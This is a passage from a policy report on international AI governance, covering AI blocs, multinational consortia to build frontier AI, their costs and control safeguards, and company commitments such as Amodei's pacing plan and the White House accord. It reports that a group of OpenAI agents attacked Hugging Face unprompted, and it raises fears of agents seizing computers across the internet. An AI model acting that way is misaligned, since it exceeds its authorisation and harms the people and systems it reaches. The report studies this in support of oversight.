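Some states belong to groups on both sides. Kazakhstan is a member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai launch. The State Department has drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* notes that the draft mentions neither China nor WAICO, and that Washington had still not sent it about a month after WAICO's founding.

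States with ties to both blocs could make the division less sharp. Kenya, for example, can learn how the safety institutes test models and then argue for similar methods in WAICO. States that buy from both sides also have a reason to press for compatible standards, because otherwise they must pay for two sets of equipment and training. A sponsor that forces states to choose risks losing members.

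In the joining example from the discussion of clubs, a state needed five other members before it gained by accepting the club's rules. Suppose China offers that state unconditional help worth 3. If the state can keep the help after joining, it still needs five other members. If the club makes it give up the help, it needs eight. Demanding exclusivity therefore makes joining less attractive, and it works only for a sponsor with very large benefits to offer.

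But overlap also lets states play one side against the other. India did this well in the 1950s, when it built steel plants with help from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain. Egypt had a harder time. After the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for the Aswan dam in 1956, Egypt seized the Suez Canal and fought a war before the Soviet Union agreed to finance the dam.

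Competition between suppliers may bring poorer countries cheaper computing power and better training. It does more harm when the benefits are meant to encourage caution. If the United States offered chips to a state that agreed to inspections, and China offered computing power without them, the state could refuse inspections and still get computing power. Any resulting accident might also hurt its neighbours.

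Working with both blocs is harder in hardware than in diplomacy. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its operations to secure a partnership with Microsoft that the American government supported. The Emirates now belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica but were not among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC named. States that want to depend on neither power could also try to build frontier AI together.

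The United States and China could stop buyers from shopping for the weakest rules by agreeing on a few minimum conditions for their AI exports. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear exports in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even though they competed for influence in many of the countries that wanted reactors. Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing not to supply a model with advanced hacking capabilities to any buyer that cannot keep it secure. This would not stop open-weight releases, which have no buyer to check, unless China also agreed to license those more strictly.

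## Multinational consortia to build frontier AI together

Most proposals for governing AI leave companies to build it, but the members of a consortium own, fund and run the project themselves, so they steer the technology directly. A regulator has to find out what a laboratory is doing, and the laboratory usually knows more than it reports, whereas an owner appoints the managers, approves the budget and can place its own engineers on the team. Joint ownership can therefore partly replace verification among the members. It does not cover outside developers, so each design also has to settle whether they may keep building frontier AI.

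The designs mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

### A single authorised laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would give one secure facility the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, the same as in Trager and colleagues' licensing rule. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. They would also check on one another and block sales of AI chips to states that stayed out. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so governments would have to inspect those too.

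MAGIC's scientists would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until they could prove the new versions safe. They would build nothing stronger until they had that proof. The first products would be scientific findings, such as medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share. Requiring proof weakens the reason to join, because nobody can yet prove that a general model of that kind is safe. Members might give up frontier AI for years and receive only the assurance that others had given it up too.

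Any state could join the consortium, perhaps after the United States and China had led the way, but only vetted scientists would see the sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a system was safe enough to release. They also set aside the question of whether governments would accept the ban.

### An allied partnership and a "CERN for AI"

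Belfield would start with a smaller group, a public-private partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European members of NATO. The partners would order a future generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would pay for larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else.

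Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter jet, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds with money and parts from allied countries. Partners joined in tiers, and those that paid more received more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He expects Washington to make the decisions in an AI partnership after consulting the others, because a consensus rule could paralyse the project and equal votes could let allies outvote the United States. Allies could always withdraw, but the F-35 shows how little protection this arrangement gives them. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey had put in more than $1 billion.

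Many people call any joint AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Each member has one vote in CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Frontier AI also has high fixed costs, but CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. If a laboratory published a frontier model, anyone who downloaded it could put it to military use.

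Belfield therefore thinks CERN is the wrong precedent for frontier AI, and considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. CERN is a better precedent for a safety research laboratory, which could publish most of its methods for testing and understanding models. Both rivals could benefit from them.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave the leading state's allies formal votes. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar recommend it as a precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), arguing that satellites, like AI, had mainly commercial uses but great strategic importance.

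In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements to found Intelsat. Members put in capital and paid for their use of the network, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. Each member's expected share of long-distance telephone traffic determined its investment and its votes. The United States began with just over 60% of each, partly because the rules counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

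New members reduced everyone's share, but their combined votes could not exceed 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. This gave the United States a veto but not complete control. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European government. On some of these matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, which stopped the Europeans from blocking a launch indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

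The interim agreements also required the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition. Washington had expected to lose influence. It accepted a later renegotiation in exchange for a quick agreement, so that it could choose the type of satellite while its technology was far ahead.

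Intelsat shows that a state with a large lead can accept limits on its own votes, and that the resulting organisation can still move quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after its founding and reached every continent by 1969. It moved quickly partly because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. An AI consortium could save time in the same way by hiring an existing developer.

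The United States shared satellites to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to forestall a private AT&T network that would have served mainly rich ones. It also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory. An American AI company needs no such permission to sell its models over the internet. But it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, which gives some allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964.

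The fall in the American share is a weaker guide to what would happen in an AI consortium. Washington gave up votes because it expected its technical lead to shrink, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that a country whose lead was growing would have less reason to do so. Many people think AI systems that help design their successors would widen the leader's advantage. If so, allies would have to secure at the start the share they want to end up with.

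Rival satellites were also much less dangerous than rival AI systems would be. Intelsat kept operating after the Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but one reckless AI project outside a consortium could cause the accident that the members had joined to prevent. Attempts to protect a monopoly can also create competitors. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite in the 1970s, the United States would launch it only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the case for Ariane, Europe's own rocket.

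### A draft treaty for AGI

MacAskill based a draft treaty on the precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as unfinished work. The nine founders would be Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes almost all leading AI chips, could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to leave room for China to join as well.

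The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to states that followed the rules, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only states would vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model or changing the values trained into it would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

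The need for six founders would restrain the United States much more than the two-thirds vote would. If companies bought all the shares on sale and the project counted only the votes of states, the United States would cast 52 of the remaining 77 votes. That is just over two-thirds, so it could meet the voting threshold without any allies.

MacAskill also wants physical safeguards, in case the leading state ignores the votes. Half of the computing power would sit outside the United States, and every founder could use a switch to shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each trained model and divide it among the founders, so that no state could use it alone. However, a switch cannot erase a copy that someone has already taken. The chips that run a model must also decrypt it, so the founders would have to trust hardware on another member's soil to keep that member out.

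Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. States that stayed out but obeyed the limit would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. States that broke it would lose AI-related trade. A permanent treaty would replace this one by 2045, or five years after the arrival of AGI if that came sooner. As with Intelsat, the founders would postpone their hardest disagreement, but by then one of them might no longer need the others.

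### Consortia without the United States or China

Other proposals assume that Washington will not share control. Middle powers are countries that have influence but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI alone. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call them AI bridge powers and want them to build frontier models together. The 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped found modern AI.

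Proponents of a multinational consortium base their case on the weakness of the alternatives. A foreign supplier can cut off access to its closed models. Open-weight models lag behind, and developers may stop releasing them once governments consider them too dangerous. A single national developer would duplicate its neighbours' spending and still fall short. Partner countries could share the fixed cost of training, and each would pay for its own use of the finished model. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive rights to the model in return. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it.

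| Design | Who may join | Who votes | Where the compute is | Who gets the model | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state | No rule given | One secure, neutral site | The project keeps it and shares the benefits with members | Banned above a limit |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, allies and Western companies | Washington decides after consulting others | The United States | The United States first, then partners | Absorbed over time |
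| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | States, by shareholding | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | The project owns it and sells access | Need permission above a limit |
| CERN for AI | Usually any state that contributes | One vote each, if it follows CERN | A shared laboratory | Everyone, if it follows CERN | Free to continue |
| Bridge-power partnership | States other than the United States and China | For the members to settle | A few sites in member states | Members, by licence | Free to continue |

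The partnership's main advantage is that it needs neither a global ban nor American consent. But it would add a competitor without slowing the others, so governments worried about an AI race have less reason to want it than governments worried about depending on foreign AI.

Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who grew up in Europe or India and have worked in California for years. They might be persuaded to return, though probably only for a project with comparable pay and computing power.

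Computing power is the larger obstacle. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in known computing clusters, according to Epoch AI, while the other G7 countries together had about 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to buy more American chips at first, so it could free its members from American models but leave them dependent on American export licences.

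### What it would cost

Cost estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion to build. A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, salaries and the next cluster.

If the cost of a training run kept rising at the assumed rate of 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill expects about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, 26 times as much. Europe and its partners could probably afford the lower figure, but they could pay the higher one only by cutting deeply into other public spending.

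The policy analyst Anton Leicht put the cost of an allied project to build frontier models at about $500 billion in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a podcast interview summarised by Tom Reed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that a narrower effort, concentrated on AI for factories, transport and other physical industries, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

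European governments have committed far less. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes investors will add €20 billion. According to Brookings, the public commitment had fallen over the previous 18 months. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five gigafactories by 2027, but the first will probably not open until about mid-2028.

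Brookings proposes using governments as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they promised to buy a joint system for hospitals, railways or power grids, companies could borrow against those orders, much as Airbus relied on early orders from airlines. The money is already in public budgets, so governments would not need to agree on new joint borrowing. But trade rules limit how far they can favour their own suppliers, and the policy would harm a hospital forced to buy a worse system.

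### Four futures for middle powers

Whether such spending makes sense depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), distinguishes four futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict them. The article's other three futures are "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large gap), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small gap) and "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small gap).

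A consortium would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, because outsiders would have no other way to get a comparable model. It would also be least likely to succeed there, because it would have to catch leaders who were pulling away. Its best chance would come if the gap between leading and open-weight models were large but progress were slower, because it would have time to build data centres and its model would still be worth having. If good open-weight models remained only months behind, most countries would do better to spend the money on using them. So far the gap has stayed fairly small for general work, though it has mattered more for hacking.

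Winter-Levy and his co-authors look for strategies that help in several futures. They think a strong position at a supply-chain bottleneck is useful in almost all of them, because it gives the United States a reason not to cut a country off. Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips already give it such a reason. Building a joint model is a much larger bet on a particular future.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also treats joint development as one of several options, including specialising in part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower. The paper points to the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and a share of the investment. Few countries have as much money or energy to bargain with. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle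 power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, saying they increasingly recognised the need for it.

### What governments have started

No group of governments has begun building a frontier model together. The EU's gigafactories are the largest shared programme, but they would provide computing power for many users, and member states are competing to host them. In November 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot that officials have compared to CERN. It supports scientists who use AI in their research, and its budget would have paid for about a quarter of that year's most expensive training run.

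The more ambitious projects are national. Japan's Noetra, which has 44 companies and organisations as investors, is developing models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, and aims to finish a general multimodal model around the 2028 fiscal year and a robotics model around 2030. South Korea pays several groups of companies to compete to build national models. Epoch AI counted eight notable Korean models for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. It added four more Korean models to its list in the first half of 2026.

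Brookings suggests starting with one joint project around Noetra and admitting more countries later. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, a supermajority would approve large allocations, and engineers would make the technical decisions. Countries could keep their own projects and their dealings with American or Chinese firms, but could not divert shared assets. This is a realistic first step, partly because Japan, South Korea and Europe have a lot of factory data. The project would not give any of them a substitute for the best American models.

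Leicht, the analyst behind the $500 billion estimate, generally prefers buying frontier models to building them. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that governments that insist on training their own waste time and money on a low-margin business that one winner may dominate. He recommends modest domestic models for essential needs and several separate contracts for the best foreign ones. In the interview, he suggests that middle powers build data centres quickly, rent the capacity to American companies, and demand in return access to any model sold in the United States. The June order cutting off foreigners' access showed that Washington can override such contracts. Leicht accepts this, and treats a joint frontier project as the only real protection if these deals fail.

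### Security and delay

Each new member of a consortium gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, worked on the Manhattan Project and passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep large undertakings secret. The project hid the bomb from the public, but Stalin knew about it from spies.

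Belfield replies that the United States already shares military secrets with close allies, and that companies protect their models poorly on their own. When he wrote in 2024, no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs. Government protection would be stronger but would slow research. Staff might need security clearance and have to work in sealed rooms without their phones. Many foreign researchers would fail the checks or refuse to take them, so the project would lose some of the talent an international effort was supposed to attract.

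Joint projects are also often late. The members of the ITER fusion project signed their agreement in 2006 and expected the first experiments about ten years later, but they now plan to start research in 2034. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a delay even a tenth as long could leave a consortium with an obsolete system.

The best reply is that results depend on how governments organise the work. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to link national cloud services. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X set standards but had little money and no single body responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. An AI consortium would need one accountable management, and its governments would have to stop bargaining over every contract. They would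 find that difficult, because they often fund such projects to win contracts for their own firms.

### Concentration of power

A successful consortium with a monopoly would hold more power than any single AI company has today. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is safer than one government, because each member fears that another will dominate it and so insists on checks. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, and any who did would have to overcome opposition from the others. Belfield adds that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack by a joint project, because its leaders could not easily plan one in secret.

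Both arguments depend on the other members having real control. An allied project would do little to reassure Beijing if the American president could override the allies, and Beijing might see nine cooperating rivals as a greater threat than one. A monopoly would also remove the check that private competition provides, because a rival firm can expose a flawed model or take in a dissenting researcher. MacAskill shares some of this worry, and thinks a well-regulated private industry might concentrate power less than an international project would.

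*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal checks for a project of this kind. Auditors would review how it handled risk, in addition to the usual government overseers, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. The leadership would also plan how to respond if a model were stolen or insiders tried to seize power. The teams' warnings would help only if the leaders were willing to listen. If the leaders were seizing power, only members with their own access to the computers could stop them.

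### Why the United States would share

American companies can already pay for frontier AI without foreign governments, so an allied consortium must offer the United States something besides money. MacAskill and Belfield both point to allied talent and secure chip supplies. Belfield adds that sharing training costs would appeal even to the United States if they reached hundreds of billions of dollars. MacAskill thinks American leaders would be most willing to join if they believed AI was about to accelerate its own development, because a secure lead would then matter more to them than what they gave up by sharing.

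The same belief could make them less willing. A president who expected AI to decide the balance of power might want sole control of it, and the government's behaviour in June 2026 suggests that in an emergency it would first try to keep the technology at home. Washington also has allied cooperation on supply chains through Pax Silica without giving anyone a vote on its models.

US allies could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to build a rival project. Belfield doubts that a rival project is a very credible threat, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China. Washington could also retaliate against a middle-power consortium before it had trained any model. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use military alliances to discourage members. Stockpiles and multiple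 suppliers would reduce this pressure but could not remove it.

The allies' position would improve if they agreed on terms among themselves first. European governments did this over Intelsat. Although they had no satellite technology to rival America's, they won a promise to renegotiate, and the renegotiation cut the American share of the vote to 40%. Today the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control equipment and components that American developers cannot yet replace. Their bargaining power will shrink if the United States succeeds in bringing more of the chip industry home.

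## Private AI developers as members

A consortium would put governments in charge of the laboratory. The other arrangements must work through companies that governments do not own, and many writers conclude that these companies need to be included, which can mean any of four roles. A company can be a source of expertise that answers governments' questions and leaves the decision to them. It can be an invited guest that attends meetings and speaks but signs nothing. It can be a signatory that makes promises about its own conduct. Or it can be a voting member that helps set rules that bind others, including its competitors, and must follow those rules even when it voted against them.

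| Role | What the company owes | Who proposes or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of expertise | Accurate information | Kissinger and Allison, whose advisory group of scientists could include company staff |
| Invited guest | Nothing beyond the rules of the meeting | Haass and Kupchan's concert, if its members chose to invite a company |
| Signatory | To keep its own promises | Bremmer and Suleyman; the Hiroshima code; the Paris Call |
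| Voting member | To obey rules it voted against | None of the main AI proposals; MacAskill would let companies buy shares but not vote |

### The argument for a seat

*The AI power paradox* makes the fullest case for including companies. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and for what, while governments neither understand the technology nor control it. They expect rules to fail if they leave out the companies that hold the real power, so they want companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They also think involving companies early would avoid a familiar cycle, in which governments give technology companies so much freedom that they overstep, and then regulate them harshly.

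They did not want companies to have the standing of states, which represent their citizens. Governments would keep a final veto, decide some questions alone, and guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials meant to regulate it. Suleyman was running an AI developer, so he was arguing for a seat that his own company might have filled.

Companies would not be members of the concert that Haass and Kupchan propose. The members could invite an AI company to discuss a topic that concerned it, as they could any other outsider, but would make decisions without it.

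Bremmer and Suleyman are right that rules must reach the companies, but that does not mean companies must help write them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, consists of central banks and supervisors. Banks comment on its drafts, and national law then binds them. The committee's record also shows the danger of relying on an industry's expertise. Its 2004 rules let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and the 2008 financial crisis showed that many of those models had understated the risks. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, sees a similar problem in AI, where companies increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

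### Who controls a developer's models

The events of 2026 only partly support the claim that companies hold the power. In June, the American government's order on foreign access led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer. But a developer can refuse some of its government's demands. Early in the year, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measure while the case continued, though in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one. Anthropic could resist because it had access to independent courts, but doing so was still expensive.

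In other areas Washington has chosen not to use its power. AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that an executive order Trump signed in June lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before its release, but doesn't require them to. The same month Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to make sure the AI systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials therefore have more say over the systems they buy than over those that companies build for everyone else.

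A company's signature is most useful when its government cannot see what happens in its labs or is unwilling to legislate. If the United States passed a strict law and could check that companies obeyed it, OpenAI's signature would add little to the government's.

### Whether a company can keep its word

A company's promise also has to withstand pressure from its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Both companies could argue that they were being realistic, but another government relying on their promises would also have to watch every competitor.

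In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that he had a gas pedal but no brake. According to Quartz (2026), he and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. They argued that a slowdown would have to apply to several companies at once to be useful.

Shareholders are a less serious obstacle than they might seem. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against investors' returns, so an investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over a cautious decision. But directors do not have to choose caution, and investors can sell their shares. Anthropic went public in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever, so a long pause would immediately affect its share price.

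Courts pose a greater problem when companies make promises to one another. Competition law restricts agreements among rivals to limit output, and customers have already sued several developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. To make such a commitment hold, the companies would need a government to order the slowdown itself or give them legal permission to coordinate.

### Private bodies that already vote

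The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives private bodies an unusually strong formal position. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Delegates vote individually, so a country's employer delegate can vote against its government. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist.

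An ILO convention needs two-thirds of the votes. Governments hold half, so even if they all agree, they need a third of the private delegates. Employers hold a quarter, which is too few to block a convention that everyone else supports. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it. The ILO therefore gives private delegates a real vote while governments keep something close to the final veto that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted them to keep.

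Employers can disrupt the ILO's work even without a blocking vote. In 2012 they rejected the view of ILO experts that a convention on trade unions protects the right to strike. The dispute kept the committee that examines governments' breaches of conventions from agreeing on a list of cases, so it discussed none that year.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Employer delegates at the ILO represent broad associations, and every country has employers. Frontier developers are a handful of companies in two countries, so most states would have nobody to send. Workers balance the employers at the ILO, but no organised group represents everyone who might suffer from an AI accident. Scientists, unions and campaign groups would all claim the remaining seat, and governments would have to choose among them. ILO delegates normally discuss a new convention at two annual conferences before adopting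 it, and by then the models that prompted the discussion would be out of date.

The association that oversees private security companies is smaller. It grew out of talks that became more urgent after guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Governments, companies and civil-society groups each hold a third of the seats on its board, and a decision needs some support from all three. Member companies accept monitoring and can lose their membership. Membership is valuable because some governments, including Switzerland's, will hire only members. An AI association could work this way if large government customers insisted on membership. But frontier developers have many other customers, so they depend less on governments than companies that guard embassies do.

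In Intelsat, the private company COMSAT managed the satellites and cast the American votes, with guidance from the government on foreign policy. An AI developer could similarly advise or even represent its government. Other members would know that the state backed whatever the developer said, but they would find it harder to tell whether they were negotiating with the country or the company.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

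In practice, developers have mostly been signatories. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu, now Z.ai, from China. Each promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level, and to publish its policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

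Companies set their own limits, no outside body judged whether they had crossed them, and a company that broke its promise risked only its reputation. About a dozen had published policies by the spring of 2025, though xAI's was a draft, and Zhipu missed the deadline. One signatory, Inflection AI, had lost Suleyman and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit and had largely stopped competing to build frontier AI by the time it signed.

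The commitments led more developers to publish such policies and let outsiders compare companies' promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that voluntary promises were never meant to be permanent, and that leaving them as they are could mean a decade without enforceable accountability.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

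Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a broader slowdown in mid-September 2026. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could seize control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

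He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. An extra year or two of work on current models, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. But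 bank supervisors have the state's power behind them, whereas evaluators invited by a company can only report what they find. Until a law requires their presence, the company could end the arrangement, though explaining why would be embarrassing.

Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Governments would handle international coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as possible, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

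Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), names China as the partner and adds that the United States should keep its export controls. China would therefore have to slow its developers while the United States kept restricting their access to chips, an unattractive offer unless China fears an accident as much as Amodei does. He welcomed the new incident channel between the two countries.

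The November essay also goes beyond promises and outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without human control, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei had already argued in June that government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A law could give evaluators a right to work inside AI companies and penalise companies that refuse them.

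### Rivals and critics

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, both responded favourably to the September essay. Altman told CNBC at the end of the month that OpenAI was already "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, the company had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. But OpenAI sets its own pace and can change it without anyone's approval, and Amodei's plan would eventually remove part of that discretion.

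In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is sincere, but thinks the public should stop trusting him with so much power.

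Amodei's wording gives this criticism some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company in the lead can accept a common limit on the pace of development more easily than one trying to catch up. But he has also asked for legislation and invited outsiders into his company, which a firm that only wanted to protect its lead would have less reason to do. The remaining disagreement is about who drafts the rules. Legislators could use Anthropic's knowledge without adopting its outline, and they could ask its smaller competitors how a limit would affect them.

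### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed an agreement that *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei, one of the signatories, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the others as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Musk.

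Each company promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A board committee would review the internal and external auditors' reports. Auditors under the accord would test the controls a company has designed, while the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would work alongside the people who train the models and might notice dangers that the controls miss. Amodei welcomed the accord as a step in the same direction, though he told reporters that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

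The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into laws "over time". Trump said about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. A company that announced an audit and then skipped it might face a claim for misleading customers or investors, but it could avoid such a claim by describing its controls vaguely.

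Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, who thinks the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubts that the public should put so much faith in the companies after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the AI race itself. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The sceptics have the better case because some of the companies' promises cover things they were already doing or had agreed to do.

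The accord would give a foreign government little to rely on, because no other state signed it and other states can see the auditors' reports only if a company publishes them.

### Chinese developers

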